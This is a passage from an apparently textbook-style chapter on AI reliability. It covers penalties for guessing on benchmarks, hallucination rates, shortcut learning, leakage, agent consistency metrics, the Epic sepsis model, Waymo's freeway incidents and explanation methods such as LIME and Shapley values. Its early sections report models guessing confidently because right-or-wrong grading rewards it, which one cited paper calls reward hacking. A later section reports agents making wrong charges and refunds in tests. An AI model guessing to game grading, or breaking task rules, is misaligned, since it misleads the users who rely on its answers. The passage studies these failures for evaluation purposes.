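k = t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when p/(1 − p) > t/(1 − t), which is equivalent to p > t because x/(1 − x) rises with x. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero removes the penalty, leaving ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

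Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. They would not try to match the penalty to real-world harm, because the harm varies too much from one use to another. A deployer can try to match them, because it has only one use to consider. If a right answer brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is above c/(b + c). Suppose that a correct automatic decision saves the refund shop $2 of staff time and a wrong one costs the shop and its customers $38 in total. The agent should then decide a case itself only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

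The proofs show that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of any real model's guessing it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues similarly and calls the result a form of reward hacking. Training experiments offer more direct support. Damani, Puri and colleagues explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that right-or-wrong rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase false answers on other kinds of question. They had models state their confidence and added a Brier score to the reward, penalizing the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 20% confidence loses 0.04. This made both the models' answers and their stated confidence more accurate.

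### How often current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The November figure comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the two figures for Google's Gemini models come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test. "Effort" is a setting for how much computation a model uses to answer.

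| Model and effort | Test version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Original, September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Original, September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Revised, November 2026 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Revised, fall 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | Revised, fall 2026 | 4% |

The table shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. It doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, because the revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

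A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the revised test, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. The leader on the benchmark's overall score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gets only about 12% wrong, but that is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. A deployer needs both the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, and accuracy, which shows how often it lacks one.

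The net score also applies the kind of penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. Each wrong answer cancels a right one, so the penalty is 1 and guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. That threshold is probably far too low for medical or legal advice.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because it learned the wrong pattern from its examples. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer. In a clinic, the model would have to help with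 the diagnosis before a doctor had marked the lesion.

To find and fix this, the developers would need photographs without ink, or pairs of photographs that differ only in the ink. More photographs from the same source would not fix it, and a randomly chosen test set would not reveal it, because ink would predict cancer in those too.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for a different shortcut in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained five copies from scratch and then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models differed only in the random numbers used during training. On the standard test, their scores matched human ratings almost equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

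The researchers then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that had learned no link between the profession and gender should, on average, rate the two pairs as equally similar. Repeating this for many professions showed how much each model relied on gender stereotypes. This varied substantially between models that scored almost the same on the standard test.

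A contrastive test changes one detail that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. The refund shop could send its agent the same request with different customer names, or in polite and then blunt language. Language models can give different answers to an identical request, so the shop should repeat each version many times and compare the refusal rates. The test finds only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend comparing results for different groups of people, which may expose a problem before anyone has guessed its cause.

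### Leaked answers

A test result means little if there is leakage, which happens when information about the test gets into training or when an input contains information the model would not have in real use. The surgical ink is an example of the second kind, because it recorded a doctor's judgment.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 72%. A deployer who relied on that score would expect 28 failures in every hundred new cases but get 40.

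Leakage is a particular concern with large language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of text that may include published test questions. Testers can check for it by comparing models' scores on published questions with their scores on similar questions kept secret. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026. The correlation between the two sets of net scores was 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions, so publication had evidently given them no general advantage. Individual models could still be exceptions, and the result applies only to this benchmark.

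Another check is to test the model on material that did not exist when it was trained. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for the previous model. Because the models might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws of the preceding three months, and Astra again did substantially better than the previous model. The perfect score was another reason to replace the original test, which could no longer measure improvement.

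Testers are now keeping more of their questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even without leakage, a test may not be enough to determine what a model has learned. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, which give different values for x − y. Similarly, many settings of a model's weights can give nearly the same test score, and which one the developers get may depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

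Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same data with the same method, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

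The average score fell because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Underspecification explains why the models' scores spread out. The researchers could not reliably predict from the standard scores which models would do better on the altered images.

They found the same kind of problem in medical models. Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for random choices late in training, varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Its accuracy seemed to vary between versions for one skin type, but the variation for the other types was consistent with chance.

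These models are old and much smaller than current ones. The study also included a larger image model that reached 86.2% on the standard test, and its versions still differed in how well they handled altered images. Repeating the experiment with 50 copies of a leading language model would be too expensive, so the evidence on current systems is indirect.

Buyers comparing finished products face a similar problem. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Intelligence Index and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, each at its highest effort setting. Yet the hallucination rates above are 59% for Astra and 4% for Carbon, though Carbon's figure is for medium effort. This isn't strictly underspecification, because the companies trained their models differently. The hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the index, so a gap of 55 percentage points changes the total by less than three points. A shop comparing only the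 overall scores would learn almost nothing about which model was more likely to invent a refund policy.

### Defect or design error?

The hospital algorithm did what its developers trained it to do. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and better training would only have improved those predictions. So one could say the algorithm had no defect and the error lay entirely with the people who chose cost as the label. This view makes it harder for a company to blame "the algorithm" for its own decision. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing such a system.

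But the objective is part of what the developer builds and the hospital buys. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, it did that badly for Black patients, and the repair was a change to the algorithm. The fault can reasonably be called a defect, since the algorithm needed repair, and also a design error, since it came from the choice to predict cost. That choice was common. An evaluation of ten widely used algorithms by the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had judged them by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer may be less to blame for following common practice, but the algorithm was still defective.

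Whether the problem is a defect or improper use depends on the product's purpose. If the manufacturer had sold the same model only to forecast spending, the model would have been sound, and a hospital that used it to ration care would have been using it improperly.

Developers can also ask whether the harm would remain if training worked perfectly. If it would, as with the cost label, they need a different objective. In BERT's case, the objective allowed gender stereotypes but didn't require them, since some copies relied on them less than others with equally good scores. Better tests could have helped the developers choose a better copy.

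Guessing is the hardest error to attribute to any one group. Benchmark designers chose the grading, developers trained models to do well on it, and customers compared the scores. Kalai and colleagues call this a socio-technical problem because better grading would change little unless the influential leaderboards adopted it.

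## Testing whether the system stays reliable when conditions change

A system that passes a test today may fail the same test tomorrow, or fail when a customer words a request differently. Three kinds of test check for such failures. The first repeats the same task under the same conditions. The second changes the conditions in ways that happen in ordinary use, such as a new mix of patients or a slow database. The third searches, within some limit, for the input that makes the system perform worst, even if that input is unlikely to arise by chance. A good result on one kind is little evidence of a good result on the others, so anyone who calls a system "robust" should say which kind they mean.

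### Repeating the same task

A score from running each task once can hide a large difference between two agents. Suppose both handle a shop's 100 refund requests with 80% accuracy. Agent A always gets the same 20 wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each request right, so its mistakes affect different customers on each run. The shop could learn to recognise A's 20 problem requests and send them to staff, but it can't do that with B.

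Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. A tester runs each of T tasks several times and records p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The variance is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half the runs.

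Agent A therefore has a consistency of 1, and Agent B has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Agent A gets 80% of requests right five times in a row, while Agent B's chance of doing so on any particular request is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

An agent that fails every task has perfect consistency, so the consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. A small number of runs also inflates the score of an erratic agent, because five successes out of five can easily be luck. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that decided every request by tossing a coin would average 0.2. Figures from the paper's preprint are not comparable with later ones. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own results page, the original formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, until several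 readers pointed out the mistake.

Other testers run each task several times and report the share of tasks an agent solves in every run, or in at least one. The right measure depends on the use. One success may be enough for a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best. The refund agent sends money on its first attempt, so the shop needs to know the share of tasks it solves in every run.

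The share of tasks an agent solves at least once can be much higher than the share it solves every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It solved 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Recorded successes also tended to be lucky, since on tasks where results varied, an agent with a recorded success usually scored lower when the researchers ran it again.

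### When the cases change

Distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those it was trained or tested on, can take several forms. In the refund shop, the inputs change if customers start sending photographs instead of descriptions. How often each answer is right changes if a bad batch of lamps makes valid claims more common. And if the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the right answer to the same request can change. An agent that learned the old limit will then make mistakes on requests that look exactly like those in its tests.

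A good test can become unreliable just because the condition it detects becomes more or less common. Suppose 1,000 people take a medical test with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of those who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who don't.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
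| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and r is the share of people with the disease, or prevalence, then

Positive predictive value = s × r / [s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)]

The test is the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy is 90% in each. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that five out of six alarms were false. Before using a published result, a deployer should find out how common the condition was among the cases tested and recalculate the result using the rate among its own cases.

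### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

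Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but it wouldn't change how well the model ranks patients, which is what the AUC measures.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs, can reveal what a doctor already suspects.

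The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward. The rise in alerts was also a warning sign that hospitals could see without waiting for diagnoses.

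Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had tuned it. They found the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
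|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% at the same sites. But performance still depends heavily on the hospital. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many cases that its own threshold of 14 caught. The table also shows that the model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet an alert there was less likely to be right than in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

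Even these figures leave out some difficult patients. The model can't produce dependable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no result. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out cases that nobody treated. It did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

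By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's prediction models did worse, and varied more, in outside studies than in the company's own. A hospital should therefore run such a model silently on its own patients before turning on its alerts, and repeat the check when its patients or procedures change.

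### A closed lane on a familiar road

Construction can change overnight how a car should drive along a road. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the zones the cars kept entering.

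Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

It is unclear from the public accounts why the cars entered the closure. The software may have failed to recognise the barriers, or recognised them and planned the wrong route. But the danger was foreseeable, because road works are common on freeways and Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May. The company made corrections after those incidents, but the problem recurred, which suggests the corrections did not cover enough kinds of closure.

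Replaying the May incidents would be a weak test of such a fix, because engineers may have designed the fix around those incidents. A better test would use types of closure that the engineers had not worked on, with different barriers, lighting and lane layouts. It would also include police directing traffic, when the usual signs and lane markings may be misleading. None of this shows how Waymo compares with human drivers overall, which depends on its injury record across all its driving.

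### The worst input within a limit

Ordinary variation gives a tester an average, but a system can do well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. Worst-case robustness is the ability to give the right output for every input within a chosen distance of a correctly handled one. Suppose f is a model, x is an input and y is its right output. If d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the limit, the model is robust at x when

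f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

For a photograph, the distance might be the largest change in any pixel's brightness. The limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the condition holds.

Random noise is a poor test of whether a model withstands small changes chosen to make it fail. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a tiny change to each can move the model's score by 0.01 in either direction. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1, while changes chosen to push it the same way move it by 100. A tester could add random noise thousands of times without getting close to 100. Even a deliberate search that finds no failure doesn't establish robustness, since a better search might find one. Only a mathematical proof covers every possible change up to a given size,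 and such proofs are difficult for large models.

Distance is harder to define for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Testers can instead agree on a set of changes that should not affect the answer and score each input by the worst result in its set. Suppose the shop writes each of 100 refund requests in ten ways, and the agent gets nine of the ten right for every request. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because every request has a wording that it gets wrong.

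The weakness is separate from the intention of anyone who triggers it. Suppose an odd phrase makes the refund agent pay an invalid claim. An honest customer may use the phrase by chance, and a fraudster may learn it and use it every day. Correcting the same fault in the agent would help in both cases, but the agent's poor robustness is a technological risk, while the fraud is malicious use.

The distinction matters most for estimating how often harm will occur. If the phrase appears in one honest message in a million, the shop can use past messages to make a reasonable estimate of accidental losses. Those messages are almost no help in estimating losses to fraud, because a fraudster chooses the phrase deliberately. A weakness that is rare enough to tolerate as a source of accidents may therefore be unacceptable if thieves can exploit it.

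### How 15 models did on repeated and altered tasks

Rabanser and colleagues studied repetition and ordinary change but deliberately left out attacks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

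Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero where they could. Results can still vary at this setting, partly because of rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic.

The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They gave each call to a tool or outside service a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error. The agent could sometimes recover from these faults by trying again. They also changed the format of data, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

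The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 75% of tasks normally and 60% after rewording scores 0.8. The score doesn't always show when an agent solves different tasks than before. If rewording made it fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it would still score 1.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that an agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers put tasks with similar confidence into groups. For group b, let n be the number of tasks, a the success rate and c the average confidence. With N tasks in all,

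Calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a task the agent solved has a higher confidence rating than one it failed. The refund shop sends cases to staff unless the agent is more than 95% likely to be right. This rule works only if the ratings are accurate and tend to be higher for good decisions than for bad ones.

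The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a Brier score for confidence. Consistency here also includes whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money on each run. Safety has a separate score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the results page, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because of how reliability is measured. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten others, mostly because it fails predictably.

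Most agents handled the simulated faults and new data formats well. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the instructions affected the agents more, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems more serious than a typo. One likely reason is that agents get an error message when a tool fails but no signal when they misread an instruction. On GAIA, an early misunderstanding can also lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

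Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations involved wrong charges and refunds.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. The choice of measures and the decision to weight them equally are partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at settings that give better answers. One could add that 26 tasks is a small sample, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

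Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure reliability in the traditional engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. They think agents' tasks and surroundings are still too open-ended for that. A narrow application such as the refund agent may be easier to assess because its operating envelope specifies its users and tools.

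They also argue that agents should have to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but not a safe replacement for that person.

### Does greater capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability tests are still needed as models improve. They point out that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

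The objection is partly right. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with average accuracy a can't have a consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. So capability forces consistency up, but mostly near the top of the scale. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each task would still have only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row.

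Results from newer models support the objection. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2, which is also in the Princeton study, succeeded in 46% of runs but solved only 12% of tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs and solved 47% of tasks in all 20. The gap between the two measures shrank from 34 percentage points to 11, a much larger improvement than the Princeton study would suggest.

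*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on 467 tasks involving long chains of software calls. The leading models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs of a task than when their success was averaged across runs. The small model GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that when models could use a lot of computation, newer ones usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

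This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, who found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Part of the explanation is that they count a task the agent always fails as consistent, whereas the share of tasks solved every time counts only successes. A small model that always fails is easier for a deployer to plan around, but it isn't useful.

High capability still doesn't guarantee consistency. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 94% of the 507 business tasks at least once, the most of any model, but only 18% every time. The leading coding agents are also inconsistent on difficult work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 engineering tasks, but on all five runs for only nine. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. A buyer who needs the first attempt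 to be right might therefore prefer Astra, even though Opus 5.5 can solve more tasks.

An AI system's good results under ordinary conditions may not hold when conditions change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared tasks in ordinary surroundings with versions that contained hazards. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the hazardous versions. This drop was nearly twice that of the five weakest models in percentage points, though the weakest models started lower and had less room to fall. Extra attempts did not make up the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones when credited with the best of four.

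GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones. Newer models may therefore be getting better at handling hazards too, but the ordinary scores did not show which model would handle them best. A shop that replaces its refund agent's model with a more capable one can reasonably hope for steadier decisions on familiar requests. It still has to test the new agent with misspelled messages, slow payment services and other problems its customers and systems are likely to cause.

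## Opacity and what explanation methods can show

Different people may need different explanations of an opaque system. In the refund shop, an engineer may need to know why the agent refuses so many valid claims, while a customer needs to know why it refused a claim for one lamp. Researchers have developed methods that explain a model's output after the fact. Some of these methods have produced convincing explanations of networks that had learned nothing, and even a correctly calculated explanation can leave out what would have changed the decision.

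### Who cannot find out what

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity as three common reasons for opacity, following a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. A bank may conceal its loan model from applicants. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but most applicants still could not read it. And if the model had millions of weights, the bank's own engineers could look at every one without learning why it refused a particular person.

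Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" if the bank could find out the reason for its decision but the applicant can't, "standard" if the bank's analysts don't know either, and "deep" if the analysts couldn't find out even with their best efforts. Shallow opacity is a matter of power, since the bank could end it at any time.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in his 2009 work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the knower's nature, human or otherwise, makes it impossible to know them all.

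Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves open which elements are relevant. A scientist can easily know the result of a whole calculation if it counts as one element, but nobody can know every addition in it, and it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more useful to an investigator because it allows for partial knowledge, such as what the car's log provided in Tempe.

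People may also lack different kinds of knowledge about a learned model. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) takes the definitions of training opacity and inference opacity from the philosopher Anders Søgaard and adds update opacity.

| Kind of opacity | Who cannot find out | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Experts, including the developers | How the training data led to the model's weights |
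| Inference | Experts who inspect the finished model | Why an input leads to a particular output |
| Update | Experts, and users who knew the old version | Why the new version gives a different output for the same input |

Training is hard to trace because small changes in the data, or even in the order of the examples, can produce a substantially different model. Individual outputs are also hard to explain, because nobody can keep millions of weights in mind.

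Updates cause a further problem for people who have learned when to trust a system. Suppose a doctor enters the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer answer is not necessarily the right one. Hatherley cites research from 2019 in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model, until they had learned how the new version behaved. The same researchers proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

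Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right. The new one gets 72 of those 80 right and 18 of the other 20, for a total of 90. It is more accurate, but its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%, and it makes eight new mistakes in cases where the doctor may have come to rely on the system. Copies of one system can also start to behave differently if hospitals update them with data from different patients, as may happen with the tuned versions of Epic's sepsis model.

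### How the main methods work

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by changing an applicant's income, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Copies closer to the original case count for more. If f(z) is the original model's output for a copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the weight for closeness, LIME looks for the g that minimises

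Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The coefficients of g are the explanation. They are informative about f only to the extent that g matches f near this case.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings. Every feature starts at a baseline value, such as zero or the average, and switches to its actual value when its turn comes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at its turn, over all possible orders. If there are n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values, the Shapley value of feature i is

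φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. With 20 features, an exact calculation needs the output for more than a million sets, so popular tools such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of these sets.

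A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Hatherley quotes an example from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a change, the software looks for the input x′ closest to the actual input x that gives the desired output y′:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

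The result depends on how the analyst measures the distance d. Paying off a debt might also have secured the loan, and it is a matter of judgment whether that is a smaller change than earning £15,000 more. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on the changed input. But the answer applies only to the current version of the model. If the bank updates it, the applicant may reach £45,000 and be refused again.

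### Two loan rules with the same attributions

Suppose a bank considers only whether an applicant has enough income and whether they have a good repayment record. Its rule could require both conditions or at least one.

| Enough income | Good record | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve |

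An applicant who meets both conditions gets the loan under the "both" rule and the "either" rule. The Shapley calculation here counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, with a baseline of zero, in which neither condition holds. Income can be added before or after the repayment record. Under the "both" rule, adding income first changes the output by 0, and adding it second changes the output by 1. Under the "either" rule, the changes are 1 and 0. Income's Shapley value is the average of the two changes, so it is one half under each rule, and the same calculation gives the repayment record the same values.

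Yet if the applicant's income were too low, they would lose the loan under the "both" rule and keep it under the "either" rule. A causal explanation has to imply what would have happened if something had been different. These Shapley values don't, even though they are calculated correctly, because averaging over the two orders removes the difference between the rules.

Other choices can reveal the difference between the rules. If the baseline is an applicant who has enough income but a bad record, the record gets a value of 1 under the "both" rule and 0 under the "either" rule. LIME can also distinguish the rules, depending on how it weights cases by their closeness to the actual case. If the actual case has a weight of 1, each case with one condition removed has a weight of 1/2, and the case with both removed has a weight of 1/4, then each condition's coefficient is 2/3 under the "both"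 rule and 1/3 under the "either" rule. If all four cases have equal weights, every coefficient is 1/2 and LIME no longer distinguishes the rules.

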